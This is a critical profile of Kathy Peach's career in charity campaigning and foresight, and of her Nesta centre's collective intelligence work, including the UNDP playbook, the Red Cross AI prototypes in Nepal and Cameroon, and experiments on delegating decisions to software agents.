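# Kathy Peach's career and her work at Nesta's Centre for Collective Intelligence

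## From charity campaigns to directing a research centre

Kathy Peach directs the Centre for Collective Intelligence, which she helped to found in 2018 at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. She previously worked in charity campaigning and in foresight, the practice of thinking systematically about possible futures to prepare for them.

Collective intelligence is what people can work out or do together, often with the help of technology, by pooling more information, ideas and insights than any one of them has. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore defines it in much the same way, but adds the purpose of tackling complex social problems. An old example is the first Oxford English Dictionary, for which thousands of volunteers posted in words and quotations. A newer one is citizen science, in which members of the public classify photographs of galaxies or count penguins for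 researchers. "Collective intelligence design", the phrase in the Centre's original name, means deliberately bringing together diverse people, data and technology to tackle a social problem.

Nesta dates from 1998, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. It is funded largely by an endowment, at no cost to the taxpayer, and has used the money to invest in young companies, advise on policy and run its own programmes, according to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge. An endowed foundation can open a research centre before any customer has asked for one. Nesta also owns the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies research on human behaviour to policy, and Challenge Works, which runs innovation prizes.

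### Campaigns at VSO and Scope

Peach's earliest known senior post was head of external affairs at VSO, a charity that sends volunteers to work in poorer countries. The main source for this part of her career is *Kathy Peach*, a short profile from Bond, the network of development organisations where she later worked. Bond credits her with leading the successful UK campaign for UN Women, the United Nations agency for women.

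VSO did run such a campaign. In her first public act as VSO's chief executive, in March 2009, Marg Mayne called on Prime Minister Gordon Brown to press other governments for a single UN agency for women. Four small UN bodies shared the work then. The best known, UNIFEM, had fewer than 100 staff and $129 million, while the children's agency UNICEF had 10,500 staff and $3 billion. VSO asked its supporters to get their MPs to write to the minister for UN affairs, and planned to send staff to lobby in New York. The UN General Assembly voted to create the agency in July 2010. VSO then started the Godmothers, a group of supporters who would watch over the agency's powers and funding. VSO's *Help women be part of decision-making* says the campaign lasted four years, and Gunda Werner Institute's *UN Women* reprints VSO's appeal to protect the new body "from people who'd like to see it fail".

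Peach's own share is harder to establish. VSO's 2009 statement carries Mayne's name, not hers. Others had also backed the idea of a new agency. A panel appointed by Kofi Annan, with Brown as a member, had recommended one in 2006, and other groups had lobbied for years, as VSO acknowledged. The British government had already included support for a stronger UN body on gender equality in its published targets. Bond says only that Peach led a campaign in Britain, which is plausible given that she was VSO's head of external affairs. It would take far more evidence to show that the campaign brought about UN Women. In 2011 Devex, a news site for the development sector, named Peach one of the 40 most influential development leaders under 40.

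She then became head of campaigns and social change at Scope, a disability charity. Bond says that while there she "masterminded" a campaign across several organisations that helped persuade the Treasury to put another £3bn into social care, the help with washing, dressing and getting out of the house that councils arrange for older and disabled people.

The events of June 2013 fit that description fairly well. Scope belonged to a coalition with Mencap, the National Autistic Society, Leonard Cheshire Disability and Sense. The coalition's report *The Other Care Crisis*, which Learning Disability Today covered, warned that a debate about older people's care was leaving out disabled adults under 65. Two days before the government's Spending Review, Scope's chief executive set out the financial case in *The social care system is on its knees* (Hawkes, 2013). According to research he cited by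 the accountancy firm Deloitte, spending £1.2bn on care for disabled people would return £700m to central government and £570m to councils and the NHS, because fewer people would fall into crisis and need more expensive help. The two returns add up to slightly more than the outlay, so Scope could present care as a saving. Hawkes also cited a petition with 45,000 signatures in support of Angela Murray, a disabled woman whose council wanted to cut her care from 20 hours a day to three.

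Chancellor George Osborne then announced that by 2015-16 "over £3 billion" would be spent on services that the NHS and councils jointly commissioned. In Scope's *Osborne’s mixed message for disabled*, Hawkes replied that the government had listened.

The figure in Bond's profile is therefore right, but calling it "additional" money for social care is generous. Osborne was describing a joint fund for health and care. Hawkes had mentioned hints that the local government department would take over £3bn from other departments' budgets, which sounds at least partly like a transfer. Hardeep Aiden of Scope, writing for PolicyBristol, did call the money additional and welcomed it. He then compared the chancellor's promise of £3bn over three years with an estimate that supporting disabled adults and older people with "low" or "moderate" needs, who were getting nothing, would cost at least £2bn every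 year.

Other charities can also claim some credit for persuading the Treasury. Age UK's *Response to Government Spending Review* (2013) responded to the same announcement by repeating the charity's long-standing argument that poor care sends people into hospital. Scope's most visible effort, Britain Cares, came late. It asked people to photograph themselves with the words "I Care" and send the picture to their MP. Disability Lib Dems' *Support The ‘Britain Cares’ Campaign And Show Disabled People You Care* (2013) was still appealing for volunteers on 25 June, the day before the announcement, when hints of the £3bn had been circulating since the previous Friday. If Scope influenced the Treasury, its earlier work with the other charities probably had more effect than Britain Cares. None of these accounts mentions Peach, which is normal for a head of campaigns because the chief executive signs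 the articles, but it leaves Bond's profile as the only evidence for the word "masterminded".

By July 2014 she had moved to Healthwatch England, the public body that represents users of health and social care and supports 148 local Healthwatch organisations. Bond gives her title there as director of communications and external affairs. She attended the committee's meeting in Nottingham on 23 July, where she took on the task of sending conference material to the local groups, according to Healthwatch England's *Committee Meeting Papers* (2014). In October she also took on finding out what those groups had done with their MPs after the launch of the annual report, according to the minutes in the *Committee Meeting Papers* (2015). Both meetings also discussed care.data, a scheme for pooling NHS patients' records, and committee members worried about whether the public knew how to opt out. A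 decade later, Peach herself would work on public trust in a government data system.

She did not stay long. She was not at the May 2015 meeting, and the August edition of the *Committee Meeting Papers* (2015) shows Neil Tester in charge of a merged policy and communications team.

### Foresight at Bond

Peach then left campaigning to become head of innovation and foresight at Bond. She worked mainly on bringing futures techniques to international charities, "to open up thinking about new development pathways", as The Conversation puts it, and on business model innovation, meaning changes in how a charity raises money and organises itself as well as in what it delivers. HagueTalks' *Kathy Peach*, a speaker profile from those years, describes her advising Bond's members on how to "anticipate and adapt" and giving a talk on how the sector could invest better in technology.

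The publication closest to this job is Bond's *An introduction to social innovation for NGOs* (2016), a briefing that accompanied a new programme of futures and innovation work. Bond produced it with Oxfam and the Social Innovation Exchange and credited the three organisations rather than any individual author, so it is better evidence of the programme than of Peach's own thinking. The briefing draws on a literature review, more than 200 case studies, interviews with over 30 practitioners and a one-day workshop with 16 charities and two donors.

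Bond found that most charities had no clear definition of innovation and tended to equate it with a new product or technology. It proposed defining social innovation as any solution with the potential to address an important development problem better than existing approaches. An idea could meet this definition before anyone had shown that it worked. Even so, the Global Innovation Fund, whose definition Bond had adapted, was turning down half its applicants because they could not show that their ideas had this potential.

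The briefing sorts innovations into nine types, including funding, collaboration, organisational structure and process. JITA, a social enterprise in Bangladesh owned jointly by CARE International and Danone Communities, illustrates funding. It had employed 4,000 women to sell solar lamps, sanitary towels and other goods door to door, which gave it an income that did not depend on grants. Oxfam's work in Tajikistan illustrates collaboration. After a review raised doubts about whether its water projects there had lasted, Oxfam stopped delivering services directly and convened a network of the organisations that managed the country's water.

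One case is an example of collective intelligence, though it isn't called that. Rainforest Foundation UK built an app that let people living in Congo Basin forests report illegal logging immediately, even without a phone signal. In early 2015, communities in Cameroon reported 40 incidents, and the foundation counted 20 of them as verified. The reports provided speed and detail that satellites often could not, but someone still had to check them. Much of what Peach did next concerned arrangements like this.

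### How the Centre began

Nesta announced its new centre in the first half of 2018. Geoff Mulgan, its chief executive, and Peter Baeck, who had led its research on crowdfunding and digital social innovation, signed the announcement, *Developing a new Centre For Collective Intelligence Design*.

Mulgan and Baeck started from the excitement over AI, including a "feverish investment boom". They saw great potential in AI, but thought that many of the biggest gains would come from combining it with human intelligence, especially that of groups, and that hardly any institution was working out how to do this. Amazon and Google had some of the skill but had shared little of it. The academic field of collective intelligence was tiny beside AI. Most research dealt with crowds and machines separately, even though much AI, they pointed out, relied on people constantly supervising and adjusting it. They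 called the missing practical craft "intelligence design". The new centre would develop it by starting from problems and then choosing technologies. Such problems included how a city could manage its air quality better and how cancer care could draw on patients' experience as well as medical knowledge.

Few people in 2018 would have disputed that AI had the money and attention, although Mulgan and Baeck gave no figures. Their prediction about where the gains lay was much more open to question. They based it on conviction and promising examples, and assumed that machines would keep needing the people around them. The need to test that prediction was part of the case for a centre with a grants budget.

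Peach made the same complaint about evidence in an interview about air pollution with The MJ, a magazine for local government. She said that climate change and ageing populations call for good collective decisions. Everyone agrees that working together matters, she said, but there is "very little research, insight or evidence on how we can do that well".

The Centre opened on 17 September 2018 with an event that Nesta ran with the academic publisher SAGE. A service designer who attended described it in Bromford Lab's *Nesta launch The Centre for Collective Intelligence Design*. Participants in one workshop tried to draft design principles for collective intelligence. They ran into a difficulty with the announcement's medical ambitions, because volunteers enjoy looking for galaxies but grow uncomfortable and take part less when the stakes rise, as in spotting cancer cells.

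### Who did what

Nesta calls Peach a co-founder, though her name is not on the 2018 announcement. It is unclear exactly when she left Bond, but she was at Nesta by 2019, when the Centre published its Playbook, a free guide to designing collective intelligence projects, with her as lead author. Mulgan spoke publicly for the Centre at the start, and Future of Good's *To Tackle the World’s Biggest Challenges, We Need This* is an interview with him alone about its opening. Nesta also credits Baeck with "establishing the centre". Most likely, Mulgan and Baeck conceived the Centre and Baeck built it with Peach, which is enough to make her a co-founder in the ordinary sense.

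Her titles changed as the Centre grew. Bond's profile lists her as co-head. She signed *Coronavirus* (Peach, 2020), an article on what the pandemic had exposed about the limits of AI, as head of the Centre. By 2023 she was "Director and co-founder", according to the OECD conference page *Kathy Peach*. Baeck also had the title of director, so the two seem to have shared the post for a time.

Peach and Baeck divided the work by subject. Peach led the partnerships with the UN Development Programme and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and oversaw the grants for experiments. Baeck looked after citizen engagement in cities, digital democracy and citizen science on climate. He also co-wrote *The Future of Minds and Machines*, a framework for how AI can support collective intelligence, and worked on HACID, a project on AI and group decisions in medical diagnosis and climate adaptation. Aleks Berditchevskaia,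 a researcher at the Centre, created the Playbook with Peach and Theo Bass. The Playbook credits Mulgan among those who helped. Mulgan, the chief executive who had argued for the Centre, left Nesta in 2019.

Peach kept up her foresight work alongside this. She wrote *Our Futures: By the people, for the people* (2019) with her Nesta colleague Laurie Smith and the futures researchers José Ramos and John Sweeney. It is about participatory futures, which are methods for involving the public in imagining and shaping the future. Organisations usually leave that job to experts and planners. Nesta argued on democratic grounds that communities should debate the futures they want and form a shared picture of them, because trust in institutions was falling and opinion was polarising. The approach connects Peach's job at Bond with her job at Nesta, since it treats foresight as something a large group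 can do. Whether taking part in such exercises restores trust needs to be measured separately.

According to Nesta, she also sat on the board of the Mines Advisory Group, a landmine-clearance charity, from 2013 to 2019, served on the Newton Fund Prize Committee in 2018 and 2020, and has been an expert adviser to the World Economic Forum on technology and society.

### A turn towards public engagement

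Baeck has since left the Centre, and Nesta now describes his work there in the past tense. The Centre has dropped "Design" from its name, though Peach's profile still uses the longer version.

The Centre's purpose has changed more than its name. In 2018 Mulgan and Baeck wanted to improve labour markets, hospitals and schools by combining human and machine intelligence. In a later description, still under the old name, Nesta was helping communities use technology to act "on the problems that matter to them". Today Nesta says that the Centre uses technology, AI, arts and design "to scale public engagement". AI was once half of the research question and is now one tool among several, and the typical client is now a public body or charity that wants to hear from citizens.

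The Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, recently asked the Centre to find out whether new party funding rules could rebuild trust in politics. The team found that most people start with strong instincts and limited knowledge, and that this can change. The Centre also worked with the British government's Incubator for AI to develop the AI Social Readiness Assessment, in which members of the public judge AI tools meant for public services. Nesta also promotes Zeitgeist, the Centre's software for group discussions, which teams have used to discuss subjects from climate adaptation to AI.

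This business is narrower than the one Nesta announced, probably easier to sell, and closer to Peach's background. At Scope she tried to bring disabled people's views to ministers, and Healthwatch England existed to do the same for patients. The hosts of the podcast *Design for Collectives* made that continuity the theme of her episode, which Audible dates to 15 February 2026. In *In Conversation with Kathy Peach*, Oliveira and Chatzimichali present her ideas on decision-making and more inclusive systems as the product of a career in international development, public health, disability advocacy and global policy.

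In December 2025 Nesta described the Centre as an enterprise it was incubating, which is a different arrangement from a research programme funded by the foundation's endowment. Peach was still its director in February 2026, when Oliveira and Chatzimichali introduced her by that title.

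## A design method and its use in development and disaster work

In October 2019 the Centre released the first version of the Playbook. Its staff had studied hundreds of collective intelligence projects and, according to Nesta, found plenty of promising practice but few tools to help an organisation design its own project. They wrote the Playbook with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in mind. Nesta had a two-year partnership with UNDP to support UNDP's new Accelerator Labs, a local innovation network that covered 115 countries by 2021.

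### How the Playbook works

A team begins by choosing one of four purposes. It can use collective intelligence to understand a problem, for instance by combining satellite images with residents' reports. It can seek solutions by looking for approaches that have worked elsewhere or inviting people to invent new ones. It can decide and act, which often involves group discussion and sometimes a vote. Or it can learn and adapt by collecting data on how an initiative is going and sharing the lessons. One project can move between purposes. Nesta's *Principles*, a chapter of the Playbook, gives the example of Public Lab, whose 100 volunteers first mapped the effects of the Gulf oil spill and later published their do-it-yourself monitoring tools for other communities. The chapter advises beginners to design for one purpose at a time.

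The team then fills in the canvas, a large sheet of paper with a box for each of five stages:

1. Define challenge: what the issue is, who it affects, what change the team wants, how soon, and within what constraints.
2. Gather data, information and ideas: what the team needs to know, where it could find out, and whether collecting the data raises ethical problems.
3. Mobilise people: who could help, what they would do, how to reach them and why they would bother.
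4. Connect and interpret: how people will share information, how the team will store and make sense of it, and what biases it may contain.
5. Create change: who has to act on the results, what they need to see first, and how the team will know whether anything is changing.

Some questions depend on the team's purpose. For example, a team seeking solutions must decide who will judge the ideas, and one making a decision must know whether it needs a consensus or a majority. Teams work through the stages in order and go back when a later answer undermines an earlier one.

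Teams can use over 30 activities and 69 prompt cards. The activities are worksheets and guides, many adapted from other toolkits, for tasks such as mapping the people with a stake in an issue or stopping one loud person from dominating a group. Each card sums up one method and gives a short example. A team would add two or three activities to the canvas in a single day and could do many more in a week.

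In the *Collective Intelligence Design Playbook*, Peach, Berditchevskaia and Bass fill in the canvas for PetaBencana.id, a flood-mapping project in Indonesia. The challenge is that floods in Jakarta close schools and block traffic, and residents and the disaster agency need to know where the water is. The data needed are the location, severity and time of each flood, which come from Twitter and the government. The people to mobilise are Jakarta's residents, who need little persuading because they already warn each other about floods on Twitter. To connect and interpret their reports, the system automatically replies to anyone who tweets the Indonesian word for flood and tags the project, asking for a photo that includes its location. It then combines the confirmed reports with official data on a live map, which residents can see on a website and an app. To bring about change, the disaster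 agency uses the map to decide where to respond first, so the software has to fit the agency's standard procedures.

The example makes the method easy to grasp, but Peach and her co-authors acknowledge that the canvas is only partly filled in. It has no entry for how the team would know whether it was creating change, or for biases in the data, although a map that relies on tweets will tend to show floods where people tweet. PetaBencana was already running, so the example shows that the canvas can describe a good project after the fact, but not whether it helps a team design one.

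Over nearly eight months, the Centre tested the Playbook with its intended users. Around 370 UNDP staff from 72 countries tried out many of the tools and helped to revise them. This is good evidence that people in very different offices can follow the instructions, but it doesn't show that projects designed with the Playbook do better than others. Finding that out would require comparing their results with those of similar projects planned in the usual way, which would be slow and difficult because few development projects are alike. The OECD includes the Playbook in a collection of toolkits for governments, but its entry describes the contents and does not assess results. Nesta called the 2019 version a beta and planned to revise it in early 2021, after a year of use in the Accelerator Labs.

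### The reports with UNDP

The partnership's main publication, *Collective Intelligence for Sustainable Development*, came out on 13 May 2021. Peach and Berditchevskaia wrote it with Mulgan, Mirko Ebelshaeuser and Gina Lucarelli, who led the Accelerator Labs. It compared the methods of more than 200 public and private organisations working on the UN's development goals and identified the 15 used most, often in combination. These included crowdsourcing, remote sensing and web scraping (automatically collecting data from websites). A UN Innovation Network launch notice of the same title gives the number of case studies as 277.

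UNDP's *Getting Smarter Together* describes itself as the first research to set out what collective intelligence design is good for in development. It highlights solving problems with many scattered contributors, monitoring the environment in real time, and creating new forms of accountability. UNDP wanted these methods to become standard practice.

A survey of this size is good evidence of what organisations do but weaker evidence of what works, since a method can be popular without being effective, and failed projects are harder to find than live ones. The case for collective intelligence therefore rests on examples, many of them persuasive, without a comparison against cheaper or more conventional approaches.

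*Collective Intelligence for Sustainable Development*, a companion report by Berditchevskaia, Peach and colleagues (2021), followed 13 projects from the Labs' first year. A Lab in Viet Nam involved people in gathering data on the informal waste economy, and another in Mexico combined several datasets to tackle violence against women. The UN Innovation Network counted five projects on complex systems, four on problem-solving during the pandemic, two on environmental monitoring and two on accountability. The claim about accountability has the least support because both of its projects were still at an early stage.

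Nesta reported that the most successful Labs projects had either worked with local charities that already knew some of the methods or spent time teaching their partners about them. The Playbook is a free guide, but it is probably not enough for an organisation that has neither experience of the methods nor someone to teach them. UNDP and the Centre continued their partnership, and on Earth Day 2024 they released *UNTAPPED*, a study of over 100 climate initiatives in 45 countries, which DevelopmentAid covered.

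### Participatory AI

The Centre's work with the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) went further, because the partners built something. The project ran from April 2021 to May 2022 with a grant from the UK Humanitarian Innovation Hub, which the British government funds. It focused on "collective crisis intelligence", the Centre's term for combining AI with information from people caught up in a crisis or first on the scene.

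The first step was to review existing tools. Nesta's *Collective crisis intelligence for frontline humanitarian response*, published in September 2021, analysed 28 of them. Peach comes first in its list of authors and Berditchevskaia first in the recommended citation; the others were Issy Gill, Oli Whittington, Eirini Malliaraki and Nasra Hussein. Nineteen of the tools gave early warning of a crisis or live information during one. Sentry Syria, for example, combined sensor data with reports from volunteer plane spotters to warn of air strikes. People in disaster zones supplied data to the tools, but only eight of the 28 had citizens or local communities as active users. Half had no connection to the working systems of aid organisations. The team found a peer-reviewed evaluation for only one of the tools.

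Participatory AI was the Centre's proposed remedy for the first of those problems. It means involving the people affected by an AI system in deciding what it is for, how it is built or how it is judged. Berditchevskaia, Malliaraki and Peach set out the approach in Nesta's *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, also from September 2021, and distinguished four levels:

- Consultation takes place outside the development work, and developers need not act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 people over six months to discuss technologies such as facial recognition.
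- Contribution means doing one task, such as labelling data, usually without meeting the engineers. After Hurricane Dorian in 2019, volunteers checked an AI system's judgements of storm damage in photos from social media.
- Collaboration involves people at several stages and brings them together with the technical team. Staff, volunteers and recipients at an American food charity helped to shape an algorithm for allocating donations, after workshops revealed that some cared most about efficiency and others about fairness.
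- Co-creation gives participants a part in starting and overseeing the project. Doctors and nurses helped to define the problem for Sepsis Watch, a tool that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, and then helped to govern its development.

The levels measure time and contact better than they measure power. Consultation is the lowest level, yet interviews with Somali refugees led a UN team to discover that goat prices tracked people's movements, and the team made them a core input to its model for predicting arrivals at refugee camps. The Dorian volunteers did far more work on the system, but they belonged to an emergency team from Montgomery County, in the United States, while the system assessed damage in the Bahamas. Berditchevskaia and her co-authors accept that participation at any level can matter, provided it can change the result. The clearest case of real power is on Wikipedia,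 where Spanish-language editors withdrew an AI moderation model after finding an error in it.

The main objection is that participatory AI takes time and money. Participants in a roundtable reported by ReliefWeb gave this warning, though they supported giving communities a voice. The co-creation projects took between two and a half and five years, and Nesta found almost none in which the co-creators were the communities affected rather than professional users. The paper also acknowledged that there was little evidence on which methods work. The OECD has since added the framework to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which is a sign of interest but not a test of the framework's effects.

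### Predicting relief needs in Nepal

The partners then built two prototypes, mostly between August 2021 and May 2022. Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response* (July 2022), by Berditchevskaia, Peach and Isabel Stewart, reports the results. Data scientists at Nesta did much of the technical work alongside local fellows, including Saurav Poudel in Nepal and Pius Ngwa in Cameroon. Nesta classed both projects as collaboration.

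People in Nepal had been telling the Red Cross for years that the blankets, tarpaulins, utensils and other goods it handed out after disasters did not always meet their needs. The first prototype, NFRI-Predict (short for "non-food relief items"), was a response to those complaints. Red Cross volunteers asked more than 3,000 households in two districts, Sindhupalchok and Mahottari, which of 22 items would be essential after a flood. The survey gave the Nepal Red Cross its first large dataset on the subject. Staff, volunteers, local officials and residents took part in workshops on which facts about a household the model should use and how to judge its performance.

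A Red Cross worker enters details such as a household's location, its size, the material of the house and whether anyone has health problems. The tool then estimates how likely each item is to be essential. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that the team chose because it is fairly easy to explain. The Red Cross could use the estimates to stock warehouses before a flood, or to ration supplies after one.

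The team tested the model on survey answers that it had held back from training. The model scored 0.91 for health and sanitary items and 0.86 for housing and clothing on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the essential items and wrongly labels few others as essential. These scores overstate the model's ability. If households called 80% of items essential, a model that always answered "essential" would find every essential item and be right 80% of the time, giving it an F1 score of about 0.89. When Nesta compared several measures, it found that the model was good at recognising essential items but poor at recognising the rest. That is a serious weakness in a tool for rationing, because the Red Cross most needs to know what it can leave out.

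Local people preferred not to use ethnicity as an input, so the team removed it, and the model's accuracy stayed about the same. In a separate check for bias, the model did worse at predicting the clothing preferences of two ethnic groups, who live mainly in Sindhupalchok. Removing ethnicity answers the worry about sorting people by it, but may also make clothing preferences harder to predict, since they may well differ between groups.

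Red Cross staff also compared the tool with their current process. In Kathmandu, 22 of them worked in eight small groups and rated imagined scenarios. Six groups expected the tool to better match communities' needs and serve the most vulnerable, and five thought it would speed up distribution. Staff in Mustang, a mountain district, also rated it above the current process, but would use it only if the team retrained it on data from their own district, a sensible condition because its training data came from two other places.

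### Answering rumours in Cameroon

The second prototype, Report and Respond, dealt with false claims about COVID-19. A Red Cross volunteer who hears a rumour sends it by text message in French. One algorithm matches it to a known category of rumour, and the volunteer receives guidance on how to reply. Another algorithm groups unfamiliar rumours together so that staff can spot new ones early.

The training data came from comments that the IFRC had already collected from communities. Five Cameroon Red Cross staff checked the labels on 530 comments in three of the eight categories. The team dropped 130 comments whose labels at least two reviewers judged wrong, and kept the other 400. It then gave a simpler version of the job to 11 volunteers, who worked on their phones after a short briefing. In a random sample of 50 of their labels, 40 were wrong, and the team could not use the volunteers'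 work. Nesta reported the failure and put it down to a dull task, technical trouble and too little guidance.

The matching algorithm had an F1 score of 0.86 on comments from Cameroon held back for testing, but its accuracy varied from about 92% for rumours that someone was making money from the disease to 58% for beliefs that the disease was real. A wrong match could send a volunteer the wrong advice during a conversation. The score fell to 0.74 on similar comments from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Nesta took this as a sign that the approach could work in other French-speaking countries, but results from one country are limited evidence for that.

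In the simplest and most useful test, five communications staff made up new rumours, phrased as people might really say them, and the score fell to 0.75. Many of the new rumours belonged to more than one category, and the algorithm had trouble giving them more than one label, although the team had designed it to do so. The technical team had not found this fault with its original test data. The discovery is the best evidence in either country that participation can improve an AI system, though the team left the repair for a later version. Peach and Berditchevskaia (2022) credited it to Red Cross volunteers in their World Economic Forum article, *Local communities should be part of designing humanitarian AI*, but the fuller report makes clear that staff found the fault. The difference matters a little, because everyone in the Cameroon workshops was Red Cross staff or a Red Cross volunteer,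 and the people whose rumours the tool would answer had no direct part in the workshops.

Seventeen volunteers in six groups compared the tool with their paper-based system, again by imagining its use. All six groups expected faster responses, and five expected to meet communities' needs better. Five groups also trusted the tool at least as much as the existing system. Nesta's summary makes the stronger claim that a majority trusted it more. All 24 volunteers who answered a questionnaire, including some who did not fully understand how the tool worked, agreed that computers should be trusted to help understand community feedback.

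Nesta found such answers encouraging but admitted that it could not tell what had produced the trust. The answers are also a reason for caution. Participants in both countries were willing to use a "good enough" tool beyond its intended purpose if it improved on what they had. They know their circumstances better than a distant ethics committee does, and refusing an imperfect tool can leave people with something worse. But participants who had just spent a day with the developers, and were rating a tool they had never used in an emergency, were poorly placed to notice its failures. Developers can learn from participants what people want from a system and which risks they will accept, but they still need a technical test and, eventually, a field trial to measure how often it goes wrong.

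### After the prototypes

Neither tool was ready for use when the project ended. The team had tested separate parts of the Cameroon system but never the whole process, and the Cameroon Red Cross had no permanent staff who could develop AI models and no digital systems to maintain the data. The Nepal model still produced false alarms and performed unevenly. Nesta published the code for both tools so that others could adopt them. The funder's page, Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders*, now lists the project as closed. Its later outputs include an online course and an explainer about a safety label for AI, but no working version of either tool.

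Peach and Berditchevskaia argued in 2022 that it was possible to build AI with local data, infrastructure and talent. The prototypes partly support that. Local people supplied the data and some of the skill, but a British foundation co-ordinated the work, the British government paid for it, and there was nobody in Cameroon to maintain the system afterwards.

The Centre drew two lessons from this. The first was to let affected people judge AI tools that others had built. It tried this with earthquake survivors in Türkiye in November 2024, then took the idea to British public services. The second was that good prototypes would keep failing to spread unless aid organisations changed how they developed them. In Nesta's *AI can change the humanitarian sector*, Peach, Alice Cordo Gallucci and Rita Marques blamed this failure on competition between agencies, a shortage of skills and the lack of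 a clear route from pilot to general use.

Between September and December 2024 they designed an alternative for the Philippines with two partners, the Start Network of aid charities and Data Friendly Space, which develops digital tools for the sector. Nineteen networks, representing over 1,600 organisations, signed up. The networks chose a shared problem, the lack of good data on communities before and during a crisis, and committed in advance to adopting the solution if it met criteria they had agreed. In Nepal and Cameroon, by contrast, the partners built the tools first and left the means of running them for later. When Nesta published the plan, it was still seeking funding for the first trial.

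## What the funded experiments found about people working with AI

The Playbook and the Red Cross prototypes did not settle whether people and machines work better together than separately. The Centre tried to find out mainly through the Collective Intelligence Grants programme, which Peach oversaw. Nesta chose and funded the experiments, later with partners, while universities, charities and companies ran them.

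The programme opened in September 2018 and received over 200 applications for grants of up to £20,000. Peach and her colleague Eva Grobbink announced the 12 winners, which included a theatre company and the Alan Turing Institute, in Nesta's *Experiments in combining human and machine intelligence for social good*. Peach and Grobbink reported the results in Nesta's *Combining Crowds and Machines* (June 2020).

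For the second round, Nesta, the Wellcome Trust, Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation created a £500,000 fund, which gave 15 experiments up to £31,250 each. The journalist Ian Steadman wrote the articles in Nesta's *Experiments in collective intelligence design 2.0* (October 2021), and Peach wrote one of the forewords. The third round had a £90,000 fund and supported three experiments. fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants, had advertised up to £30,000 for experiments that would combine AI and collective intelligence to help the UK recover from COVID-19. In an article for FE News, Peach promised a report on the three experiments in early 2022.

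### A game about shared risk

"To make better decisions, delegate to AI" was the first of seven insights Nesta drew from the 2020 results. It came from the Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, which used a game called the collective-risk dilemma. Researchers use the game to model problems such as climate change, where everyone has to give something up to avoid a shared loss.

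Six players start with 40 units of experimental money each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 units, everyone keeps their remaining money. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it.

| What the group does | Final pot | Each player who pays ends with | A player who pays nothing ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pay 2 a round | 120 | 20 | – |
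| Five pay 2 a round, one pays nothing | 100 | 2 on average | 4 on average |
| Five pay 24 each over the game, one pays nothing | 120 | 16 | 40 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | – | 4 on average |

Paying two units a round is a good deal if everyone does it, but players are tempted to pay nothing and hope the others cover the shortfall. If five players have each put in 20 and the pot is at 100, they would do better to add another four each and keep 16 than to refuse and expect 2. The free rider then keeps 40. If too many players count on others to pay, the group fails.

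Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, compared people playing for themselves with three other arrangements. Some participants handed the whole game to one of five software agents. Three agents contributed a fixed amount every round, either nothing, two units or four. Another contributed only when the other five players had together contributed 10 units or less in the previous round, and the last only when they had contributed 10 or more. Other participants set the rules of their own agent. In the third arrangement, three people played alongside three agents copied from successful groups, without knowing which players were agents.

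| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached 120 |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Agents that people picked | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Agents that people customised | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Nesta gave the success rate for people alone as 64%, which is impossible with 12 groups. The small number of groups is a bigger problem. Results should be counted by group because the six players in each one react to one another, so their results aren't independent. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 out of 12 and 13 out of 15 would still appear in about a third of such experiments (p ≈ 0.36 on Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). Two more successes among the human groups would have raised their success rate to 83%.

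The human groups also came from an earlier study by the same lab, *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos and Grujić, 2020), so differences between the two sets of participants may explain part of the gap. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in an early version of *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* that the pandemic had stopped them from running more sessions with customised agents and mixed groups.

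These agents were also much simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Each followed a rule or two, and none of them learned anything or understood the game, whereas today's AI models can interpret instructions in ordinary language and carry out long pieces of work. Delegation changed the timing of people's decisions. They had to commit to a plan before seeing what anyone else did, and could not abandon it out of greed or resentment, which is why Fernández Domingos and colleagues call the agents "commitment devices". They also mention an earlier experiment in which people behaved just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in every situation, with no talk of programming an agent, so a paper form might have worked as well.

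Of the 89 people who had picked an agent and answered the question, 75% said they would rather play for themselves next time, as did 65% of the 48 who had customised one. Nesta interpreted this as a wish to stay in control. The preference may also have been sensible, because payoffs varied more between players when agents took part. Someone whose agent paid four units every round could spend nearly everything they had while others in the group paid little, and could not intervene. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

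### A larger test with a different answer

Several of the same researchers later ran a much bigger version online, with 460 people in 115 groups (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*). They cut the groups to four players and the target to 80, so a fair share was still 20 out of 40 units. They also lowered the chance of losing everything to 50%. This made the gamble more attractive, because players in a group that contributed nothing would keep 20 units each on average, the same as if they had all contributed their fair share.

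This time, groups that delegated did worse than groups that played for themselves. In the first game, 42 of the 71 delegating groups (59%) reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 others (84%). When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups playing for themselves succeeded, compared with only about half of the delegating groups. But when players could pay only 0, 2 or 4, as in Brussels, the success rates did not differ significantly.

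Groups that delegated to programmed agents had trouble hitting the target because an agent cannot be adjusted in the ninth round, while a person watching the pot can pay a bit more. Some of these groups paid far too much and others narrowly missed. Selfishness was not the cause, since people who delegated programmed their agents to pay in more often, and in the version with three choices their groups overshot the target, with an average pot of almost 92.

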